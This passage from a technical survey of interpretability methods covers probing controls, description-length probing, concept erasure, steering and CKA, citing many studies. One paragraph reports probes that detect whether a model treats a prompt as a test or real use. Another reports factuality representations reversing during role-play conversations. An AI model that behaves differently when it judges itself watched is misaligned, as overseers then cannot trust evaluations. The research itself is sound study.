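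The random labels in a control task must follow a rule that also applies to new data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every text gets its own random label, held-out accuracy on the control task is always close to chance, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus a constant.

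The right control depends on what the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task. Copying states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could do well by estimating a state's position. For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

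Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters for a word's base form (the "walk" in "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. In early layers, linear probes identified the base form with 80 to 100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero at every depth, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy for base forms. But a word's base form and its random control label both follow almost entirely from the word itself, so a probe that recognised every word would do about equally well on both tasks. Selectivity measures what a probe can predict beyond word identity, so it isn't informative when the concept is nearly identical to word identity.

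*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe. It tested a method that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, and the method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's criterion, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A control task is meant to measure what the probe can learn by itself, but the task can be learned because the model's hidden states identify the words.

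Description-length probing measures how much data a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. It is based on a thought experiment in which two people have the same hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first few labels directly. Both people then fit the same probe to those labels, use its predictions to encode the next batch, and repeat this until no labels remain. Each label encoded this way takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave it, so good predictions make the message shorter.

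Suppose 1,000 texts each have one of two equally common labels. Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 from the 101st text onward, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it reaches that level only after 800 texts, the total is about 830 bits. The probe ends up equally accurate in both cases, but the concept is much easier to learn in the first. Voita and Titov (2020) report in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that this measure is more informative and more stable than a standard probe's accuracy. In a study of training, it could show that a concept is still becoming easier to extract after accuracy has levelled off.

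### Surface cues

A probe can generalise to new texts and still depend on something other than the concept, such as a few telltale words. To check for this, researchers fit a second classifier using only the suspected cue. A bag-of-words baseline, for example, uses how often each word appears and ignores word order. If it reaches 88% and the probe reaches 91%, the hidden states have added at most three points over word counts. Abdelwahab and colleagues got 87% accuracy for ambition from averaged embeddings, which are nearly a bag-of-words baseline because embeddings don't yet contain any context.

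Word-based baselines can be strong. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared multilingual BERT, an early transformer, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. It measured how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained when a probe used each representation. In English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, fastText did as well as BERT or slightly better. BERT did better in all eleven languages at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, but its largest advantage was only 12% of the initial uncertainty.

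The baseline should use the cues that are likely to be in the data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) studies probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. It compares them with classifiers that use only prompt length or special formatting tokens. It also tries random directions with the same statistics as the probes, to check that the particular direction matters.

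A probe fitted on minimal pairs, as in the OLMo study of moral vocabulary, may still learn only a list of words. A stronger test fits the probe on one kind of text and applies it unchanged to another, with new topics, formats or grammatical constructions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, and tested them on three other datasets. The probes were almost perfect on the paper's own synthetic sentences. This is good evidence that they learned more than a list of words, although synthetic sentences may be easier to judge than natural ones.

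Probes can also do much worse on texts from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies probes that predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. It measures agreement with the real grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On average, the probes scored 0.141 above a baseline on texts from the same collections as the training data, but only 0.043 above it on texts from new collections. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on cues such as the learner's language and the topic of the text.

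### A correctness direction that does not transfer

Ribeiro and colleagues' study of computer programs uses both minimal pairs and transfer tests. They made each pair by applying one of 20 kinds of small edit to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a statement. They kept an edited program only if it failed the problem's tests, which left 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. A larger version of the data added rewritten copies of the faulty programs, for example with different variable names, that failed in the same way. These copies made it harder for a probe to rely on the code's surface form.

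The difference-of-means direction separated held-out pairs with 83.3% accuracy for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. Ribeiro and colleagues then applied it to their original task of choosing the correct program from four candidates, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The wrong candidates were a language model's failed attempts, which could differ from the correct program in algorithm, structure and style. The researchers compared directions from several sources on this task. The figures are averages over four models and several choices of prompt and token.

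| Data used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs and failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Another set of problems, MBPP+ | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Problems written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Single-bug pairs from the same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Single-bug pairs plus rewritten copies | 19.0% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction from single-bug pairs did slightly worse than guessing, even though the pairs came from the same programming problems. The choice of layer explains part of the failure, because the layer that best separates the pairs isn't the best one for ranking candidates. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even the best possible layer gave only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for a direction fitted on the benchmark's failed attempts. Using the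 first principal component or many more pairs made almost no difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself differs from judging an independent attempt. Adding surface variety by rewriting the copies didn't improve transfer, which supports this reading. However, the artificial bugs may not resemble the mistakes that models make, and the loss on HumanEval was only about five points. The study also covers only Python and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

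The 56.7% also needs caution, because the data behind it pair the benchmark's correct reference solution with a language model's incorrect attempt. The direction may therefore partly separate two styles of code. Neither set of pairs isolates correctness in general, and calling both directions "correctness" would hide how differently they rank the same programs.

### What an untrained model can already do

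A probe may pass all these tests and still reveal little about training. A model with random weights gives different words different vectors, and its layers mix these vectors without erasing the differences. A linear probe can often recover word identities from the mixed vectors, and for many tasks word identity is nearly enough to predict the right label. A fair baseline should therefore use the same kind of probe on the untrained model, with the same texts and settings.

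Hewitt and Liang made a version of this comparison by passing ELMo's word embeddings through recurrent layers with random weights. The linear probe's results for parts of speech, in percent, were:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

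A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate on parts of speech than a probe on random weights, but it is 10.5 points less accurate on random tags. The probe therefore has less access to word identity in the trained layer and must get more of its accuracy from something else, so the 0.3-point gain may understate what training taught the layer about parts of speech. Ranking ELMo's two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. The ranking of two checkpoints could reverse in the same way if accuracy fell slightly while the concept became less dependent on individual words.

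This baseline kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so it isolates what training added to the processing of context. In a fully untrained model, such as Pythia's first checkpoint, the embeddings are untrained too. Researchers may need both baselines, because a large gain over the fully untrained model could come entirely from better embeddings.

The amount of data used to train the probe also matters. Hewitt and Liang describe work by Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that untrained recurrent networks came close to trained ones at tagging parts of speech. The trained networks had a clear advantage only when the probe was trained on fewer examples. With plenty of data, a probe can learn the task from word identities, which hides much of what the network's own training contributed.

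### A direction whose meaning changes with context

Most studies fit and test probes on short, isolated texts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction for factuality keeps its meaning when the same question comes at the end of a conversation. The main model was Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

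They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the hidden state at the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to separate correct from incorrect answers. To summarise its performance on a set of questions, they used a margin:

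margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)

A positive margin means that the probe generally scores correct answers higher, and a negative one means that it has the two reversed.

In a preliminary test, the researchers told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and gave it two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin also became negative, meaning the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The first probe may therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary prompts is usually the true one.

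Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day prompts to the training data, labelled according to the real facts, to get a direction that such prompts couldn't reverse. They tested it on two prewritten conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

The margin stayed roughly the same on general facts throughout both conversations, but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own accuracy also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras. The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably read factuality, starting about a third of the way through the network.

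The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so the effect wasn't caused by using someone else's words. In a staged argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. The change was much smaller when the context was a clearly fictional story that the user had asked for. Lampinen and colleagues think the hidden states adapt to the role the model is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same.

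The evidence covers only a few conversations and concepts, and the question itself may influence the role the model plays. In smaller Gemma models, the reversal was weaker at 12 billion parameters, and there was little change at 4 billion. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the harder questions too poorly for the other tests. People can also dispute what counts as a correct answer about a model's consciousness, which is one reason the researchers included the conversation about chakras.

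Even so, the results show that a factuality probe can pass a held-out test and a deliberate attempt to mislead it, and still fail on a particular topic in a particular conversation. Fine-tuning can change the role a model adopts in response to the same prompt, so a probe's scores might reverse between checkpoints even if the model's knowledge stayed the same. Testing each checkpoint in several contexts would help to distinguish a change in role from a change in knowledge.

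### Can a hidden state contain more than its input?

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection to probing. They treated a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the hidden states *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The model computes the hidden states *R* from the sentence *S*, and processing can't create information about the label *T*, so *I(T; R)* is at most *I(T; S)*. But different sentences almost always produce different hidden states, so in principle we could recover *S* from *R*. By the same rule, *I(T; S)* is then at most *I(T; R)*. The two must therefore be equal, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does.

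The proof needs only distinct hidden states, so it generally applies to an untrained model too. In this sense, every checkpoint contains the same information about a concept. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that just learns the task. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex it is. They criticise selectivity for penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and point out that the best solution to a control task is a look-up table with no learned weights.

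The usual reply, in line with Alain and Bengio's point about raw pixels, is that probes measure how easily information can be extracted. This matters because the model's own layers also have limited capacity. Attention and feed-forward steps begin by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so they can use a linearly readable concept immediately, while an entangled one needs more processing.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is a meaningful question and recommend that future work focus on it, but they say researchers had not yet rigorously defined ease of extraction. It could be defined by linear accuracy or by description length, and the two may not always agree. The objection therefore limits what studies of training can claim, but doesn't undermine them. A rising probe score supports the claim that a concept became easier for this kind of probe to read, but not that the model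 acquired information it previously lacked.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe may fail because the concept is absent, because the probe is too simple, or because the researcher looked in the wrong place. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, researchers used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states during the reasoning. The best linear probe was only 31.85% accurate, little better than chance. An attention probe, which can combine hidden states from many tokens, reached 87.98%.

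The same attention probe reached only 28.24% accuracy when the researchers trained it on random labels, so its high accuracy wasn't just a result of its capacity. They suggest that the model updates the answer only at certain points and doesn't keep it in every token's hidden state. The linear probe couldn't read the answer from a single hidden state, but the information was available across the sequence.

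A probe can also fail because of its labels, as with the Othello model whose board became readable once Nanda and colleagues labelled the pieces by player instead of colour. Too few examples is another common cause, since a weak signal is easy to miss among thousands of dimensions. One check is to probe for a concept known to be readable, using the same number of texts and the same settings. If that probe also fails, the experiment was too weak to detect much.

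With enough data and suitable labels, a failed linear probe is evidence that no linear function of those hidden states predicts the concept well on those texts. The concept could still be represented in another layer, at another token or in a nonlinear form. If a linear probe fails at an early checkpoint and succeeds at a later one, a researcher can fit a more flexible probe to both. If the flexible probe already succeeds at the early checkpoint, and a control task rules out memorisation, training probably reorganised information that that probe could already use. If both probes fail early and succeed late, the concept is more likely to be new.

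## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can pass every test in the previous section and still show only that a concept is readable. Researchers usually want to know whether the model uses the concept too. For sentiment, there are three separate claims to establish:

- Sentiment is readable: a linear probe can predict it from the hidden states.
- Sentiment affects the output: if the model's information about sentiment changed, its predictions would change too.
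- The effect runs through the probe's direction: moving the hidden states along this direction is enough to change the predictions.

To test the claims about the output, researchers change the hidden states and measure what happens to the predictions.

### Why a readable concept may have no effect

A probe can read information that the model does not use. Suppose the first entry of a model's hidden states is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but the weights applied to this entry are zero in every later layer and in the output matrix. Each layer adds its output to the existing state, so the entry survives to the end of the network and a probe is perfectly accurate at every layer. Flipping the entry's sign, however, would not change the model's predictions.

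Now suppose that the second entry is a copy of the first, and that later layers respond to the copy but not to the first entry. Sentiment then affects the output, but a probe can read it equally well from either entry. A probe with all its weight on the first entry is perfectly accurate, but moving hidden states along its direction does not change the output. A penalised probe would split its weight equally between the two entries. Moving hidden states along its direction would change the output, but less than moving them the same distance along the second entry alone.

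Trained models retain information that their task doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built a training set of 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb is in the past tense, so tense can't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

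They then probed both versions for tense, using a small network with one hidden layer. In one recurrent model, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both versions.

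Ravichander and colleagues trained recurrent and bag-of-words models on a narrow synthetic task that depended only on the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect it well above chance, though less accurately in models with smaller hidden states. The results show that unused information can persist, but not how common this is in current language models, which predict all kinds of text and so have more use for features such as tense.

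### Erasing a concept by repeated projection

Concept erasure tests whether a model needs a concept by removing it from the hidden states and letting the model continue from the altered states. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, which has three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept, with weights *w*.
2. Remove the component along *w* from every hidden state: *h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w*. The probe now gives every input the same score.
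3. Fit a new probe to the altered states and repeat, until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

One round of removal is often not enough. In the earlier example with two correlated dimensions, the best classifier has weights of (1, −0.9), while the class means differ by (1, 0). Removing the component along the weights leaves some of the difference between the means, so a new probe is still 60% accurate. A second round removes the only remaining direction, along with everything else the hidden states contained.

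Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on word vectors with male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. A classifier with a hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained much of the information in a nonlinear form.

### LEACE and the condition of equal means

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula. The formula is based on a theorem that all classes have the same mean hidden state if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average cross-entropy than a constant guess. The theorem also holds for any other loss that is convex in the classifier's score.

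Equal class means can be proved sufficient as follows. If the loss is convex, replacing each class member's score with the class's average score never increases the average loss on that class. For a linear classifier, this average is the score of the class mean. So if all classes have the same mean, a linear classifier can do no better than giving every input the same score.

To see why equal means are also necessary, start with a classifier for two classes that ignores its input and always predicts the true share of inputs with the concept, π. The gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

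π(1 − π)(m₀ − m₁)

If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, and moving the weights slightly towards *m₁ − m₀* reduces the loss.

Many edits to the hidden states can make the means equal. LEACE chooses the linear edit, allowing for a constant shift, that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. It first rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes the directions that covary with the labels, and finally reverses the rescaling. For two classes, this amounts to

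h′ = h − s(h)(m₁ − m₀), where s(h) = w · (h − m) / w · (m₁ − m₀)

Here *w* is the linear discriminant and *m* is the overall mean. The classifier's weights determine how far to move each state, and the difference of means determines the direction.

In the two-dimensional example, LEACE replaces each state's first entry with 0.5 plus 0.9 times its second entry. Both class means become (0.5, 0), and the average squared change is 0.44. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the whole component along the difference of means. Even if it moves every first entry to the overall average of 0.5, the average squared change is 1.25, because it also discards the variation that the first dimension shares with the second. In practice, mean projection can still alter representations much less than repeated rounds of nullspace projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022)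 reports that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, with less disturbance to the other relations between words.

The theorem doesn't rule out good accuracy or AUROC, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC. Suppose inputs without the concept all score 0, while three quarters of those with it score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups have a mean score of 0, but the AUROC is 0.75, and with equally common classes a threshold of 0.5 gives 87.5% accuracy. The theorem also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable across all professions combined but still readable among nurses.

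### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. In the main experiment, BERT received complete sentences and reproduced each word with 94% accuracy. They then erased one property at a time from the last layer by nullspace projection and measured the accuracy again. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

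| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
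| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, but erasing them did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, although six cases are too few to detect a moderate correlation. The damage from erasing grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because removing 738 random directions from its 768-dimensional hidden states did nearly as much damage.

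Elazar and colleagues also checked whether erasure had removed more than the intended property by supplying the correct labels as additional input and retraining the output step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other useful information too.

When the experiment was repeated with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Erasing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. The errors were consistent with the loss of part-of-speech information. Accuracy fell by 66 points on determiners such as "the" but by only 9 on nouns, and BERT replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

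*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with complete sentences and better erasure methods. In this repeat, nullspace projection failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties tested. For the 45 tags, word accuracy fell to 14.6% after erasure but to 4.9% after random removal. LEACE removed only 45 directions and passed the control, with word accuracy of 71.0% after erasure and 94.0% after random removal.

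Erasing the 12 tags with LEACE reduced word accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study. BERT seems to use part of speech, but much of the original drop probably came from removing other information too. Erasure experiments are therefore better evidence that a model uses a concept than of how much it uses it.

### When other copies of the information take over

If erasing a concept has no effect, the model may still use it elsewhere. Erasing phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer seemed to make no difference, but erasing them at layers 5 to 7 did reduce accuracy when the target word was hidden. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier erasure removed, from nonlinear traces or from the hidden states of other tokens. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, a probe on later layers was only 6 to 13 points less accurate than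 usual.

Researchers can check for this by fitting new probes to the later layers or by erasing the concept at every layer. *LEACE* calls the second method concept scrubbing. Researchers fit an eraser for the first layer, run the altered states through the next layer, fit a new eraser there, and continue through the last layer.

Scrubbing part of speech from Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size raised it only to 0.63. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 1.96. This is strong evidence that both models rely on information that scrubbing removes. But the scrubbed Pythia model does worse than a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, which would have a loss of 2.66 on the same test data. Part of the damage probably occurs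 because later layers can't process the altered states normally.

Erasing a concept can also remove correlated concepts that share its direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studies a direction that predicts when a model will fail on medical questions. Erasing this direction reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but the paper estimates that 88% of the signal along it is shared with computation the task needs. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model was using its information about failure to reach correct answers.

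Random directions are also a useful control when an effect is small. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tests networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and finds that linear probes can read many properties of the puzzles. Removing a probe's direction changed the networks' behaviour about as little as removing random directions, and much less than intervening on the whole hidden state. So the networks depend on their hidden states, but there is no evidence that they depend on the probes' directions in particular.

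### Steering and what success shows

Steering moves hidden states along a direction instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

Here *v* is a direction for the concept, usually of length 1, and α sets how far to move. The researcher makes this change at one or more layers while the model writes, then checks whether the text expresses the concept more strongly.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some readable directions steer well and others don't. They measure a concept by the total probability of next tokens that express it. For a small α, the change in this probability is approximately α times the product of three factors:

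- Capacity is how much moving along *v* changes the scores of likely next tokens.
- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where *q* is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when *q* is one half and only 0.01 when *q* is 1 in 10,000, so the same push has 50 times less effect.
- Alignment is the correlation between whether a token expresses the concept and how much its score rises.

The experiments covered 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Poor alignment could make steering suppress the concept. In a typical context, next-token predictions were sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the model's width. These directions varied with the context. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, while linear probes had only 38% more.

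Shafran and Geva then restricted probe training to the sensitive directions. Median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Many directions can therefore be used to detect a concept almost equally well, even though they differ greatly in their effect on the output.

Successful steering shows that moving hidden states along *v* causes later layers to promote the concept. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the concept this way, because a large α can push hidden states well outside their usual range. One way to judge the size of a push is to compare it with the distance between the two class means. If *v* is the full difference of means, α = 1 moves the mean hidden state for inputs without the concept to the mean for inputs with it. If steering works only at α = 20, it relies on hidden states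 that the model may never produce on its own.

The main control is to add random vectors of the same length. If these also make the text angry or incoherent, the effect isn't specific to the concept. Researchers should also measure fluency as α increases. In Shafran and Geva's experiments, while the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. Large shifts to other tokens appeared only as fluency declined.

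Another option is to copy in a hidden state from a different input, since that state is more likely to be within the usual range. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used this method with the candidate answers in a model's written reasoning. The effect depended on which candidate the copied state represented, and a change of the same size without that content had almost no effect.

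A steering experiment that finds no effect is informative only if the method has worked where an effect was expected. In the same paper, the researchers ran this check before testing the reasoning. They steered the state at the answer itself, where a change should have been easy to produce, and none of 400 answers changed. They concluded that the steering method didn't work in their setting and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

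### When steering starts to work during training

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025; published as *Linear Steerability in Language Models*) applied steering to checkpoints from a whole training run. The main model was CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, with a checkpoint every 15,000 steps. The researchers first fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly on dialogue, because the base models often replied to a message with unrelated text.

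The researchers studied anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. ChatGPT wrote 1,500 short scenarios (for anger, someone pushes into a queue, for example), and each experiment used 256 pairs of scenarios with contrasting emotions. At every checkpoint and layer, the researchers saved the last token's hidden state for both scenarios in a pair. They took the first principal component of the normalised differences as the emotion's direction and added it to the top ten layers with α = 40. ChatGPT rated the emotion in the replies, using a steered reply from the finished chat model as the standard for a score of 10.

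Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect increased sharply. The model could express anger when suitably prompted well before this point. Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early. Steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and the results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

The directions changed over the same period. She and her colleagues measured the inner product between each direction and the hidden states of new scenarios. Before training was 48% complete, the values for anger looked like noise. After 68%, they exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers. The cosine between directions from different checkpoints also dropped suddenly at about the time steering began to work.

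They ran a similar experiment on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using directions that separated correct from incorrect answers. Early in training, steering made the model less accurate, and it became helpful only later:

| Questions | Training completed when steering began to help | Training completed at the largest jump in inner product between layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 65% | 63% |
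| RACE | 90% | 93% |
| ARC-Easy | 98% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |

She and her colleagues suggest that such jumps could help identify when a model becomes steerable. The two columns agree closely, but on RACE and ARC-Easy the jump came after steering had begun to help, so it couldn't have been used to predict that steering would help. On ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, steering helped only at the final checkpoint, so the exact timing is uncertain.

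Prompts could already produce angry text when early attempts to steer with the estimated anger direction failed, so those failures don't show that anger had no effect on the output. The model may not yet have developed a single direction that promotes anger across contexts. Or it may have had one that the principal-component method missed because other differences between the scenarios varied more. She and colleagues report that differences of means can give similar patterns of inner products, but they leave the comparison of steering results to future work.

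The fixed strength of the intervention is another concern, because if hidden states typically grow or shrink during training, α = 40 is a different change relative to their size at each checkpoint. She and colleagues used this value throughout, but they also mention that effects were most pronounced at about 10 for the Crystal models and 3 for Amber, the other model they studied. They don't report a control with random directions. Rating every reply against the finished model's steered output may also favour later checkpoints, whose writing is more similar to that model's.

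The 68% figure therefore applies to one model, one way of estimating the direction and one steering strength. Scaling α to the typical size of the hidden states at each checkpoint, and also steering with random directions of the same length, would show whether the sharp increase is specific to anger. Steering an early checkpoint with the difference of means would help show whether the direction was missing or just hard to find.

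## What centred kernel alignment measures

One study tracked emotion directions through training by taking the cosine between directions from different checkpoints. This comparison is valid only if each dimension of the hidden state plays the same role at both checkpoints. If a model keeps the same arrangement of texts but moves it to different coordinates, comparing the coordinates one by one will suggest a large change. CKA avoids this problem by comparing the relations between texts at one checkpoint with those between the same texts at the other.

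### The same arrangement in different coordinates

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that a transformer's hidden states can change coordinates completely without affecting its predictions. The change uses an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects vectors and so preserves their lengths and angles. If we multiply every embedding by *Q*, we can adjust the weights so that each attention or feed-forward step undoes *Q* on the hidden state it reads and reapplies *Q* to the output it adds. The output matrix then undoes *Q* at the end.

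The proof must also account for the normalisation between these steps. Many models use RMSNorm, which rescales each hidden state according to its length, and a rotation doesn't change that length. Others use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the state's entries. The subtraction treats one direction differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the rotation works only after a researcher moves the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

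Training doesn't rotate a model in one step like this, and neighbouring checkpoints probably share most of their coordinates. But a model can make the same predictions in different coordinates, so the coordinates may drift over a long run, and there is no reason to expect two separate runs to share them.

A dataset of four texts shows the problem. Let *a* = (1, 1, −1, −1) record whether each text is in English or French, and let *b* = (1, −1, 1, −1) record whether it is favourable or unfavourable. At the first checkpoint the activation matrix is *X* = [3*a*, *b*], so language affects the hidden states three times as much as sentiment does. At the second checkpoint, every hidden state is rotated by a quarter turn from its position at the first.

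| Input | Language (a) | Sentiment (b) | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The hidden states of the four inputs still form a rectangle with sides of 6 and 2, and each input has the same neighbours as before, even though the cosine between each input's old and new hidden states is 0.

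### From inner products to CKA

The first step in computing CKA is to take the inner product of every pair of inputs at each checkpoint. For the first checkpoint, this gives the matrix *K = XXᵀ*:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
| Input 2 | 8 | 10 | −10 | −8 |
| Input 3 | −8 | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| Input 4 | −10 | −8 | 8 | 10 |

The matrix for the second checkpoint, *L = YYᵀ*, is computed the same way. A function that gives such a similarity for each pair of inputs is called a kernel, hence the name of the method.

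The second step is to centre the activations. Both columns of *X* already average zero, so centring doesn't change them. If we have only the matrix of inner products, *K*, we can centre it by computing *HKH*, where *H* is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/*n*.

*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) shows why centring matters. In its example, every point is at −1 or 1 on a line, and its label is the same as its position. The kernel for two points is the product of their positions plus 1, and the paper compares it with the product of their labels. The positions predict the labels perfectly, so the alignment score should be 1. Without centring, the score is 0.71 when the labels are evenly split, and it changes with the split. Centring makes it 1 for any mix of the two labels.

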